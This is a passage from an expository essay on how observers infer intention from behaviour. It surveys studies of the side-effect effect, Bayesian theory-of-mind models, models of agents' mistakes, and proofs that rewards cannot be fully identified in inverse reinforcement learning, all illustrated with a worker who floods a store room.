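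Separate questions also let participants say that Hank had both aims. But this can't be the whole explanation, because someone who thinks malice is only 12% likely should answer no when asked about it directly. Participants in the 2015 study read several stories, so a bad trade may have looked more sinister beside a good one. Asking separate groups the two kinds of question about a single story would show how much the format matters.

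### When people call a side effect intentional

The good-intention prior seems to conflict with a well-known finding about harmful side effects. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about the chairman of a company. In one version, a vice-president tells him that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants the profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The other version replaces "harm" with "help".

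Most participants who read about the harm (82%) said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while most who read about the benefit (77%) said that he did not help it intentionally. This pattern is called the side-effect effect. Knobe found it again in a second experiment, in which 42 people read about a lieutenant who sends soldiers to take a hill without caring what happens to them. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said that the lieutenant put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 70% said that he did not intentionally do so. Across both experiments, participants gave the agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame but only 1.4 for praise.

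Yet the damage to the environment is merely foreseen harm, since the chairman would have approved a harmless programme just as readily.

Much of the conflict with the good-intention prior comes from the wording of the questions. In Knobe's *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, 63 people read the same stories and answered one of two questions. When asked whether the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally", 87% said yes, but only 29% said it was his "intention" to harm it. When the effect was helpful, the figures were 20% and 0%. Levine and colleagues asked adults why the agent acted, which is closer to Knobe's question about intention.

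They also point out that people learn about the chairman from his stated indifference, whereas the story about Hank contains no such statement. The good effect can explain Hank's act, but profit explains the chairman's act whether the environment gains or loses, so people don't need to assume that he cared about either outcome.

The side-effect effect may arise because people say "intentionally" to avoid seeming to excuse the chairman. To test this without using that word, Knobe asked 77 people whether it sounded right to say that the chairman harmed, or helped, the environment "in order to" increase profits. On a scale from −3 to 3, the harm sentence averaged 0.6 and the help sentence −1. The asymmetry therefore doesn't depend entirely on the word "intentionally", though a mean of 0.6 is only weak agreement.

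### What breaking a norm reveals about the agent

Uttich and Lombrozo (2010) argue in *Norms inform mental state ascriptions* that the side-effect effect need not be a bias. A norm gives people a reason to follow it, so following it reveals little about a person. A speaker who wears an academic gown at a graduation ceremony probably does so because the occasion requires it, but wearing the same gown in a café calls for an explanation, such as a wish to look scholarly or a mistake about the date.

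We can treat the chairman's decisions in the same way. Suppose an observer starts with a 70% probability that he cares about the environment. If the profitable programme also helps the environment, suppose he would approve it with 95% probability whether he cares or not. The observer then learns nothing from his approval about whether he cares. If the programme harms the environment, suppose he would approve it with 20% probability if he cares and 95% if he doesn't. His approval then raises the probability that he doesn't care from 30% to 67%.

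The chairman says in both stories that he doesn't care about the effect on the environment, but Uttich and Lombrozo argue that only the harmful decision shows how he ranks the environment against profit. They suggest that this low ranking may be enough for people to attribute a desire or intention to harm, or that people call an act intentional when the agent passed over an obvious alternative. Under either explanation, the chairman did not aim to cause the harm, just as the worker with foresight did not aim to ruin the goods.

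To separate norms from outcomes, Uttich and Lombrozo kept the chairman's decision the same and changed the industry's standard. In both versions, his programme had a 25% chance of harming the environment, and did harm it. The standard allowed programmes with a risk below 45% in one version and below 5% in the other. They used a similar design to test a convention with no moral content. In that story, a programme turned the company's products black, and the industry's convention was either dark or light colours. Across all the stories, the 300 student participants thought it more appropriate to call the side effect intentional when it broke the norm.

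The differences were small. In a repeat of the environmental story with 431 students, the average rating out of 7 was 4.96 when the chairman broke the standard and 4.42 when he kept to it. When Uttich and Lombrozo gave people the original chairman stories on the same scale, harm scored 5.3 and help 1.4. Changing the industry standard therefore changed the rating by about half a point, while changing harm to help changed it by almost four. Uttich and Lombrozo suggest that people still applied their own norm against environmental harm when the industry permitted the risk. This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test.

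Another of their experiments reversed the norms by having the agent work for a supervillain instead of a superhero. The usual pattern appeared for the superhero's helper but disappeared for the villain's henchman, whose job was to do as much evil as possible. For the henchman, helping scored slightly higher than harming. Participants' own views of good and bad did not reverse. This is better evidence that norms matter, but with 96 participants spread across 12 versions, the experiment does not show precisely how much.

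If breaking a norm reveals something about the agent, it should help people predict what he will do next. In another experiment, 156 students predicted the future behaviour of the chairman and of a doctor who ignored a side effect of a treatment. Compared with predictions for agents whose past conduct was unknown, predictions shifted more for agents who had caused harm than for agents who had caused a benefit. Predictions became more negative even for the latter, perhaps because indifference to a benefit also breaks a norm.

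Later evidence is less favourable. Papadopoulos (2024) used psychiatric diagnoses to change which norms people applied to an agent, but people's ratings of intentionality did not change accordingly. Proft, Dieball and Rakoczy (2019) describe a different account by the philosopher Richard Holton, in which a person breaks a norm intentionally just by breaking it knowingly, but conforms to it intentionally only if the norm guides what they do. This explains people's judgements about the chairman without attributing a hidden wish to him. It also means that "he did it intentionally" can be partly a statement about the norm.

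### Learning from labels that already contain norms

The obvious way to teach a learner about intention is to have people label examples. Suppose a worker in each of two workshops diverts floodwater to save machines, knowing it will ruin a colleague's goods. One workshop forbids such sacrifices and the other allows them. If witnesses in each workshop speak as people did about the chairman, they may call the damage intentional in the first workshop and unintentional in the second.

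A learner who trusts these labels will find that both workshops seem to punish intentional ruin and excuse the rest. This rule fits every case but misses the difference between the workshops, because the witnesses had already used each workshop's norm to decide what to call intentional. Inferring the norm from their labels is therefore circular. To apply the rule to a new case, the learner would need a witness who already knew whether the workshop allowed the sacrifice.

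The learner can avoid this by treating the label as evidence about both the agent's mind and the norm:

P(mind, norm | act, label) = P(label | act, mind, norm) × P(act | mind, norm) × P(mind, norm) ÷ P(act, label)

The trolley model infers an agent's desires together with the norm the agent follows. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) also uses a theory-of-mind approach to infer norms from behaviour. Here the learner must also infer which norm the witness had in mind when choosing the label.

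Suppose a witness says that a worker ruined the goods intentionally. The learner starts with a 10% probability that the worker wanted them ruined and a 90% probability that he merely foresaw it, and thinks the workshop is equally likely to forbid or allow the sacrifice. The act is equally likely in every case. The example uses Knobe's figures for the probability that the witness would say "intentionally", which are 82% if the sacrifice is forbidden and 23% if it is allowed. The 23% is a rough stand-in, since Knobe reported it for a helpful side effect.

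| Worker's state of mind | Workshop's norm | Prior | Probability of "intentionally" | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the ruin | Forbids sacrifice | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Wanted the ruin | Allows sacrifice | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Foresaw the ruin | Forbids sacrifice | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Foresaw the ruin | Allows sacrifice | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The probability that the workshop forbids the sacrifice rises from 50% to 73%, while the probability that the worker wanted the ruin rises only from 10% to 17%. A learner who took the witness literally would have treated the worker as malicious, and could then learn the wrong rule from the mislabelled case.

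The benefit depends on how strongly the norm affects whether people call a harm intentional. The small differences that Uttich and Lombrozo found suggest that 23% may be much too low an estimate of how often people do so when the local norm permits the harm. If the figure were 70%, the probability that the workshop forbids the sacrifice would rise only to 53%, and the probability of malice only to 12%. The learner could then infer little about either from the word "intentionally", and would need better evidence because a better formula would not help.

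Asking witnesses separately what the agent was trying to achieve and what he expected to happen should produce cleaner labels, since far fewer people said that harm was the chairman's intention. But almost everyone agreed about Hank's aim, even though the story contained no direct information about it. A learner that counted those answers as 60 independent observations of Hank's mind would mistake a shared presumption for something people had seen.

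## Telling an accident from a harm the agent foresaw

A learner who cannot ask anyone what the worker expected has to infer it from where he went and what he could see. The worker with foresight and the ignorant worker have the same aim and differ only in their beliefs about the store room, so the learner cannot tell them apart by their aims alone.

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped the 2009 model's assumption that agents know everything about their surroundings. Their model uses an agent's movements to infer what the agent wanted, believed and saw.

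### Inferring what someone saw and believed

In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spaces. The student can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far space. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

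People who watched this concluded that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least. They also thought he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building. That truck was nowhere in the scene, so they were explaining his route by attributing a false belief to him.

The model reaches the same conclusion by treating the student as a planner who sees only part of the world. For a single action, Bayes' rule becomes:

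P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the observer's prior. The term before it covers perception, on the assumption that the agent notices whatever is in his line of sight. The agent then updates his belief based on what he saw and chooses an action by the softmax rule, with a small penalty for every step. The full model repeats this along the whole path.

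An observer can therefore reason forwards, from what the agent could see to what he believed, or backwards, from what he did to what he must have believed. Both methods help in the valve example. Suppose the workshop is almost empty, so that turning the valve saves machinery worth only 0.5. The malicious worker gains another 1 from ruining the goods. The worker who knows about the goods and cares about them loses 2. The second column below gives the probability that each of the three workers would turn the valve with β at 2. The priors are still 0.05 for malice, 0.45 for foresight and 0.50 for ignorance.

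| Hypothesis | Probability of turning the valve | Posterior from the act alone | Posterior if he had also passed the open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Foresight | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Ignorance | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.22 |

From the act alone, the observer concludes that this was probably an accident, because a decent worker who knew about the goods would rarely sacrifice them for so little. In the last column, the worker has also just walked past the open door of the store room, and anyone who does so has a 90% chance of noticing the goods. This cuts the probability of ignorance to 0.05 before the observer considers the valve. The remaining probability is split between malice and foresight in the same proportions as before. Once the observer considers the valve, malice becomes the most likely explanation.

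The example leaves out a worker who knew about the goods and didn't care. He would turn the valve as often as the ignorant worker. An observer who couldn't see whether a worker had passed the door would have to make an assumption about how common such callousness is.

### How well the model matched people

Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of 73 scenarios like the student's walk. Participants rated how much the agent liked each truck and what he had originally believed was in the far space. The table compares the full model with three alternatives, using correlations on scenarios not used for fitting.

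| Model | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Agents always have true beliefs | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Movement costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The full model matched people's judgements of beliefs less well than their judgements of desires. Desire ratings depended mostly on the type of scenario, such as whether the agent checked the far space and turned back, while belief ratings also shifted with small changes in the layout. The model predicted this difference in variability. When Baker and colleagues averaged the results within each of seven scenario types, the model's correlations with people's ratings rose to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs.

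The model that assumes true beliefs was also worse at inferring desires. An observer who wrongly assumes that an agent knew the facts has to explain the agent's behaviour by something the agent wanted, and if the behaviour caused harm, the observer may infer malice.

The motion-cue model uses no mental states, only fitted links between movement towards a place and each rating, yet it predicted belief ratings about as well as the full model. Baker and colleagues object that its predictions fell mostly into two clusters and that it needed new weights for each experiment. It also predicted desire ratings much less well than the full model did. Still, the belief ratings alone would not show that people reason about an agent's mind.

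A second experiment, with 176 participants, provides better evidence. Participants saw the path of an agent looking for his favourite open food cart, but not where the three carts were. They knew which carts he preferred, and that either of his two favourites might be closed. In one scenario, the agent sees the cart to the north, walks on until he can see the one to the west, then returns to the north. Participants inferred that his favourite was in the west but closed, and that his second choice was in the north. Across 19 scenarios, the full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for motion cues. An observer who can't see into the store room might similarly infer from a worker's route what he had found there.

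We can infer more about an agent's beliefs from his path when those beliefs affected it. When the student went straight to the Korean truck, both people and the model drew weaker conclusions about what he thought was behind the building. Similarly, we can infer less about a worker's beliefs if he turns the valve without looking into the store room. If he first goes to the door to check, he shows that he was unsure, and what he does next depends on what he saw.

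Emotional reactions are another source of evidence. Wu, Baker and colleagues, in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, varied whether an agent wanted, expected and caused an outcome, and asked people to infer her mental state from her reaction. Participants could infer her desires in every condition. When she observed the outcome but did not cause it, their ability to infer her beliefs depended on whether they saw her react only to the actual outcome or also to the expected one. A worker's dismay at seeing the ruined goods may therefore show that he didn't want them ruined, but not whether he knew they were there.

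All these studies measure whether the model or the participants draw the expected conclusions about invented agents, who have no real beliefs to check those conclusions against. Pöppel and Kopp tested models on real behaviour. They had people steer a figure through mazes with different parts of the layout or the identity of the exits hidden, and scored each model on how well it predicted people's next moves. Switching between simpler models, each suited to one kind of uncertainty, predicted moves better than a full model that considered every kind at once, and needed less computation. This is indirect evidence about belief inference, but it suggests that a learner can follow what someone is doing without considering every possible belief.

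### False beliefs, slips and planning errors

A person can also cause an accident without any false belief. A worker who knows what is in the store room may bump the valve with his elbow. Another may know that the pipe leads to the goods but, in his hurry, think only about getting the water out of the workshop. In both cases the damage to the goods is accidental, though the second worker may have been negligent.

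The 2017 model can account for few such cases. Its softmax rule lets agents occasionally take a worse action, but otherwise they plan well given their beliefs. Baker and colleagues excluded five other scenarios from their analysis because the agent's path didn't fit the assumption of rationality.

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a planner that can go wrong in several ways. It may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone spelling a word has a misspelling in mind. It may overlook a later obstacle, because it plans only a limited number of steps ahead and carries out that partial plan before planning again. It may also slip, taking some other available action instead of the one it planned.

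To infer the goal, the observer simulates hundreds of such planners, with various goals, alongside the real agent. After each observed step, the simulated planners that would have acted the same way gain weight. A goal's estimated probability is the share of the total weight held by planners with that goal. Because the simulated planners make mistakes too, a goal can remain likely even after the agent does something that makes that goal impossible to reach.

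The first experiment used a maze with single-use keys and three gems, some behind locked doors. In one animation, the agent uses a key to open the first door on the way to the red gem without collecting the two other keys, and gets stuck at the second door. The 18 participants recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened. A standard model, in which agents plan perfectly and err only in single actions, instead raised the probability that the agent wanted the yellow gem, because only that gem was still within reach. The model treated the result of poor planning as evidence of what the agent wanted. An observer using it might likewise conclude that the worker who forgot where the pipe led had wanted the store room flooded.

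In the second experiment, 27 participants watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", people realised it was aiming for "pear", while the standard model gave a higher probability to "reap", which could be reached from "paer" in fewer moves. The full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks, higher than any version with one kind of mistake removed. Simpler models did slightly better on some sets of animations, including the maze animations where the agent's only mistakes were slips. Alanqary and colleagues fitted the parameters to the same judgements, but the full model kept its advantage across most of the parameter settings they tried.

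People were much better at noticing a mistake than at saying what had gone wrong. When Alanqary and colleagues asked about the last two animations, 81% of participants in the maze task and 70% in the block task noticed a mistake if there was one, and none reported a mistake that wasn't there. But they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. A rule that treats a slip more leniently than a careless plan depends on telling the two apart, so a learner shouldn't rely much on onlookers' accounts of which it was.

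The timing of a correction may help identify the kind of mistake. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of someone who leaves home without their keys. Turning back after one step looks like a slip, while turning back at the bus stop looks like a failure to plan. An agent with a false belief should correct the mistake when they can first see the truth, as the student did after rounding the building. A worker who turns the valve back at once, before he could have seen into the store room, probably slipped, but if he turns it back only after opening the door, he probably hadn't known what was inside.

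Neither model covers every kind of accident. The 2021 planner shares the observer's knowledge of its surroundings, so it can slip or plan badly but never holds a false belief. The experiments with both models also involve no harm to anyone else, so they don't test whether a victim makes people more or less willing to infer a mistake.

### From simulated physics to moral judgement

In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) sought to explain how people make moral judgements about harm in moving scenes. Earlier work by Iliev and colleagues had linked visual features, such as how far an agent travels to push someone into danger, directly to judgements of wrongdoing. Sosa and colleagues argue that these features matter because of what they reveal about the agent's mind and causal role in the harm.

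The animations by Sosa and colleagues show an agent, a patient and a fireball. The fireball burns the patient, who cannot see it. The agent can see it and is immune. In an early draft, they describe the inference in terms of reward and cost. The cost is the force the agent exerts, added up over time in a physics simulation. An agent who works hard to push the patient into the fireball must have expected a reward that was worth the effort. The model therefore estimates the desire to harm from the effort, and predicts a harsher judgement when that desire is stronger.

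An agent's effort sets only a lower bound on how much they wanted the harm, since someone may badly want a harm that takes no effort to cause. The published model also takes into account how far the agent's action caused the harm.

The three experiments varied the movements and the questions:

- In the first, 46 people compared 11 pairs of clips and said which agent behaved worse. They chose the agent who had exerted more effort 79% of the time, and a majority did so for 10 of the 11 pairs.
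- In the second, one group rated the effort in 17 clips and another group made moral judgements about them, 83 people in all.
- The third had 233 participants, 24 of whom failed an attention check. Separate groups judged effort, causation, the agent's responsibility and how bad the agent's behaviour was.

The second experiment did not settle whether effort and causation explain moral judgements better than visual features do. Effort and causation together correlated with the judgements at 0.91, but a model based on eight visual features reached 0.97. The two were too close to separate on answers held back from the fitting. Whether the agent moved at all correlated with the judgements at 0.92 by itself. These comparisons used effort as reported by other participants. Effort calculated by the physics simulation correlated with those reports at 0.91, but with the moral judgements at only 0.72.

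The third experiment supported the mental-state account more clearly. Effort alone predicted judgements of badness better than the visual features did, and adding causation did not improve the predictions. Effort and causation together predicted judgements of responsibility better than either did alone, and better than the visual features did. A learner who treated badness and responsibility as the same judgement would miss this difference.

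The design has a serious limit for telling accidents from foreseen harm, because every agent can see the fireball and so none pushes the patient into it out of ignorance. The model also counts only the effort that served the harm, so an agent who first runs in circles gets no extra blame for it. It is fairly clear which effort served the harm in these scenes, but in a real trace that may be disputed. For example, a worker who strains at a stuck valve shows how much he wants it open, but his effort shows a wish to ruin the goods only if that was why he wanted it open.

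### How much error to allow for

A learner has to decide how often people make mistakes. Suppose two valves stand side by side, one leading to a drain and the other to the store room. A worker who knows this, and knows about the goods, turns the valve to the store room. The observer gives malice a prior of 0.05 and expects a malicious worker to choose that valve with a probability of 0.95. A decent worker would turn it only by a slip. The posterior for malice then depends heavily on the assumed slip rate:

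| Assumed slip rate | Probability of malice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 |

An observer who assumes slips are impossible must conclude that the worker chose the harm, while one who assumes they are common enough can excuse almost any harm. False beliefs create the same problem, since an observer who can freely assume the worker misunderstood the pipes can explain the flood without malice.

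The assumed slip rate can depend on which other mistakes the model includes. In the block task, Alanqary and colleagues' full model fitted people's answers best with a slip rate of 0.05. When they removed either planning mistakes or confused goals, the best-fitting rate rose to 0.20, the highest value they tried. Raising only the slip rate from 0.05 to 0.20 in the valve example would lower the probability of malice from 0.50 to 0.20.

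Behaviour can't always show whether a harm was an error or an aim, but a learner can narrow the possibilities. It should be able to estimate the slip rate from harmless acts, such as how often workers turn the wrong tap when nothing depends on it, although people may take more care when they could do damage. Repetition also helps to rule out slips. At a slip rate of 0.05, the probability of malice rises from 0.50 after the worker turns the wrong valve once to 0.95 after he does so on a second, separate occasion. Repetition is less useful for ruling out a false belief, because a worker who thinks the store room is empty will go on flooding it until he finds out that it isn't.

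The acceptable risk of error also depends on what the judgement is for. Kupfer and colleagues argue that people weigh evidence about mental states more strictly when they blame or punish than when they praise, because blame harms its target and may provoke retaliation. Praise depends more on actions and outcomes. A foreman might therefore check carefully whether a worker knew about the goods before making him pay for them, yet thank another for saving goods he didn't know were there. A learner who saw only the thanks would have little reason to suspect that the workshop's rules depend on what people believe.

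## Why behaviour alone cannot always settle the intention

In the example with two valves, the probability of malice fell from 1.00 to 0.09 as the assumed slip rate rose from 0 to 0.50. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who assumes nothing about how people turn wishes into actions can't work out their wishes from any amount of behaviour.

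### The planner and the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair. The reward function says how much the person wants each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into conduct, and it includes all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. The result is a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

planner(reward) = policy

The observer also gets the complete policy, which specifies what the person would do in any situation, so a lack of data can't be the problem. The observer only has to split that policy into a planner and a reward.

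There is more than one way to do this. The worker with foresight values saving the machines at 2.2, ruining the goods at −0.5 and turning the valve at −0.2. Turning it is therefore better by 1.5, and he turns it. Now reverse all three numbers, and reverse the planner too, so that it always picks the action that serves the worker's wishes worst. This second worker wants the machines destroyed and the goods ruined. Turning the valve is worse for him by 1.5, so he turns it as well. In general, if −p is the planner that treats every reward R as its opposite, then:

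(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

The same is true under the softmax rule. Changing the sign of both β and the values leaves their product unchanged, so each worker turns the valve with probability 0.95.

Watching the two workers elsewhere doesn't help. In an empty workshop, both the decent worker and his perverse double would leave the valve alone. The trolley model's test for intention doesn't distinguish them either, because it treats an outcome as intended if the choice depends on it. Neither worker would turn the valve without the machines, so by this test both intend to save the machines, although the perverse worker hates that result.

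Any reward fits any policy, because an observer can always suppose a planner that produces the observed conduct whatever the person wants.

### Why simplicity does not choose between them

Scientists usually prefer simple explanations, but that preference gives little reason to reject the perverse worker, even though it seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. By this measure the two workers are almost equally simple, since turning one into the other takes only two minus signs. We also can't assume that the decent worker has the shorter program, because reversing the perverse worker gives back the decent one, and a programming language can express "pick the worst" as briefly as "pick the best".

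Other odd explanations are just as short. The worker may want nothing and turn valves by reflex, or he may attach a reward of 1 to whatever he does in each situation and 0 to everything else. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce his policy, and these two add only a few lines to that policy, so they are close to the minimum length. An observer who accepted either would never find an intended harm, because the worker would either have no aims or care only about his own movements, not about what happens to the goods.

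Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that an explanation people would accept as reasonable is longer than these. It would have to include the exact strength of each human bias and explain why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's views of what counts as rational also differ between cultures and sometimes change from one day to the next.

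They call this part a conjecture, and it is open to doubt. Human conduct is complicated, so a reasonable explanation can be long and still be the shortest way to produce it. If people act by pursuing wishes with imperfect reasoning, the shortest program for their conduct might contain both the wishes and the reasoning, and the odd explanations would be that program with a few lines added. The argument about the perverse worker doesn't need the conjecture, so it is harder to dispute.

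### Using what we know about human planning

The main reply is that observers don't have to start without assumptions. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which wishes are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. The good-intention prior is an assumption about wishes, and a softmax rule with a positive β is one about planning.

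We can test many such assumptions once we grant that people broadly pursue what they want. A foreman could offer a bonus for sending water to the drain and count how often workers still turn the wrong valve. Armstrong and Mindermann cite some methods that infer short-sighted planning together with preferences, and others that estimate how far ahead players think in simple economic games. The previous section described a model that covers several kinds of mistake.

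But these tests measure how large people's errors are, and can't rule out the perverse planner. A perverse worker who hated bonuses would also send the water to the drain. The observer has to assume that people aren't like this, though the assumption is so modest that little is lost in practice by making it. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* makes the related point that we attribute preferences to people to find out what they want, not to predict them better. Either explanation would be enough to predict the worker, but applying an intention-sensitive rule requires choosing between them.

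It is harder to choose between explanations when both are plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, meaning she matches his bet and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Her plan is sensible in both cases, even though she wants opposite outcomes.

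Knowing how Alice decides would reveal the difference, because one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. Watching her play another hand, this time knowing Bob's cards, might also reveal it. That evidence helps only because we already assume that Alice tries to get what she wants.

Agreement among observers doesn't show that their assumptions are correct. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) showed 47 adults part of the route an agent took to collect components for an unknown product. Each product could be built in many ways, and the study used tasks on which two models disagreed. The model that favours easily predicted plans correlated with people's average ratings at 0.92, and full inverse planning at 0.77. The observers seem to have shared a shortcut, but the study did not test whether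 people collecting components actually plan as the shortcut implies.

So the reply deals with the most extreme explanations, but the observer still has ordinary uncertainty about planning, which can be enough to change a verdict.

### Several rewards for the same conduct

Even if the observer knows exactly how the worker plans, including his value of β, the worker's behaviour can still fit several rewards. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward do not change behaviour, so that an observer could not tell the rewards apart even with unlimited data.

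One such change, which matters a great deal for intention, is to move rewards between an action's possible results while keeping the average the same. This doesn't affect the choice, because when results are uncertain, only the average reward matters. Suppose the store room holds goods on 60% of days, and the workers can't tell which days those are. One worker regrets ruining goods. Turning the valve is worth 1 to him if there are goods and 2 if there are none, which averages 1.4. Another resents his colleague, and turning the valve is worth 2 to him if it ruins goods and 0.5 if it doesn't. This also averages 1.4, so the two workers turn the valve equally often, and an observer can't tell them apart by watching more floods.

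Skalse and colleagues call a second kind of change potential shaping, after earlier work that introduced it:

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here Φ assigns an arbitrary number to each state, and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. Along any path the additions cancel, except for an amount that depends on the starting state and that the agent's choices cannot change. A worker might therefore enjoy seeing the water head for the store room and then feel equal distress when it arrives, yet behave just like a worker who felt neither.

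A learner who only wants to copy the worker in the same workshop can ignore this ambiguity, since all these rewards favour the same actions there, but it is a problem for one who wants to judge him or predict what he would do elsewhere. If both workers knew that the store room was full, turning the valve would be worth 1 to the one who regrets the loss and 2 to the resentful one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of an action's results change, a reward that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can give the action any average value.

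Later work has restated the problem without removing it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for every reward that fits a given softmax-style policy over a limited number of steps:

reward = log P(action | state) − γ × the expected ν of the next state + ν of the current state

The function ν measures how good it is to be in each state at each time. It can take any values as long as it is zero at the end, and each choice of ν gives exactly one reward that fits the behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) treats this ambiguity as a property of the model that no better estimator can remove. It describes two conventions for picking a single reward, one from econometrics and one from machine learning. A convention makes the reward unique, but the observer still needs a reason to think that reward is the worker's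 own.

### The same wishes with a different plan

An observer may know how the worker values every outcome, and what he expects to happen if he turns the valve or leaves it alone, and still be unable to tell what he intends. His intention also depends on his causal model, which is his beliefs about what causes what.

Suppose the goods are bales of cloth. One worker thinks the store room is large enough to hold the water. Another thinks the water will run back into the workshop unless the cloth soaks some of it up. Both expect turning the valve to save the machines and ruin the cloth, and leaving it alone to do the reverse. They care equally about the machines and the cloth, so they are equally likely to turn the valve.

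The test for intention distinguishes the two workers. If the cloth stayed dry, the first worker would still have a reason to turn the valve, but the second would not, because he would expect the machines to flood anyway. He needs the cloth to get wet, just as the agent on the loop track needs the trolley to hit the man, so the soaking is a means for him, while it is a side effect for the first worker. An observer could discover this by seeing what each worker does after someone has moved the cloth.

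### What other situations can settle

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar puzzle in a maze. An agent always takes the shortest path to a square x, which passes through a square y. The agent may value only x, or it may also value y, though less. When the walls are moved, its route shows that y is rewarding too. In a further maze, the agent chooses y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows how much it values y relative to x.

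Some ambiguity remains in every maze. Adding the same amount to the reward of every square, or multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, never changes what the agent does. Amin and Singh consider this harmless, like choosing between dollars and cents. An agent that values every square equally may behave in any way, so no behaviour can rule out complete indifference.

They prove that an experimenter with full control over the environment can settle everything else. The experimenter lets the agent choose between pairs of states, keeps the winners, and repeats this until only the best state is left. The same method finds the worst. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, and those odds give the value of the state. Each experiment can test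 many states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states, and a precision of about one hundredth of the range of values, the method would take around 20 environments.

Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which they could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best method's largest error on any square averaged more than 5. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, that average was 0.27. With mazes chosen at random, it was 0.97 at best.

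These results would separate the worker who regrets ruined goods from the resentful one, but they depend on the agent planning perfectly, understanding each new environment and keeping the same wishes throughout. The perverse worker would still go undetected, since he behaves exactly like his decent double in every environment. The method would also have trouble with the worker who relies on the cloth if he were wrong about the cloth, because it assumes that he and the observer agree on how the water flows.

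### How long two goals look the same

We can also measure in advance how long people's goals could stay unclear in a given place. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, define worst case distinctiveness as the largest number of steps an agent can take along a best path before its goal becomes clear. This is the length of the longest opening sequence shared by best paths to two different goals.

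In their example, a passenger enters an airport hall with a gate for domestic flights on one side and a gate for international flights on the other. The passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn, so the measure is 4. One well-placed barrier reduces it to 0 without making either route longer, because the first step then reveals the destination.

Such a barrier isn't always available. Keren and colleagues tried removing actions in four sets of standard planning problems without making any goal harder to reach. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, their better search method found an improvement in 47% of cases in one set and 9% to 21% in the others.

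The original version assumes that agents take the best path, that the result of each action is certain and that everyone can see everything. Later versions relax some of these assumptions. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, allow for worse paths, and Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh (2017), in *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems*, allow for uncertain results. *Plan recognition design* measures how soon an observer can tell which plan, as well as which goal, an agent is pursuing. This is closer to what an intention-sensitive rule needs, since two workers can both be trying to save the machines while only one of them uses the cloth to do it.

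With a single valve, the workshop does as badly as possible on this measure. The quickest way to save the machines and the quickest way to ruin the goods are both to walk to the valve and turn it, so the worker can finish either plan without revealing which it was. Removing an action can't help because both goals need all of them, so the workshop needs another way to get rid of the water.

### A second drain

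Suppose there is a second drain, just as close, that would have carried the water away without touching the goods, but the worker floods the store room anyway. A malicious worker would do this with probability 0.95. A worker who knew and cared about the goods would do it with probability 0.10, perhaps because he slipped or doubted that the drain could carry all the water. A worker who did not know about the goods has no reason to prefer either outlet, so his probability is 0.50. The priors are the same as before.

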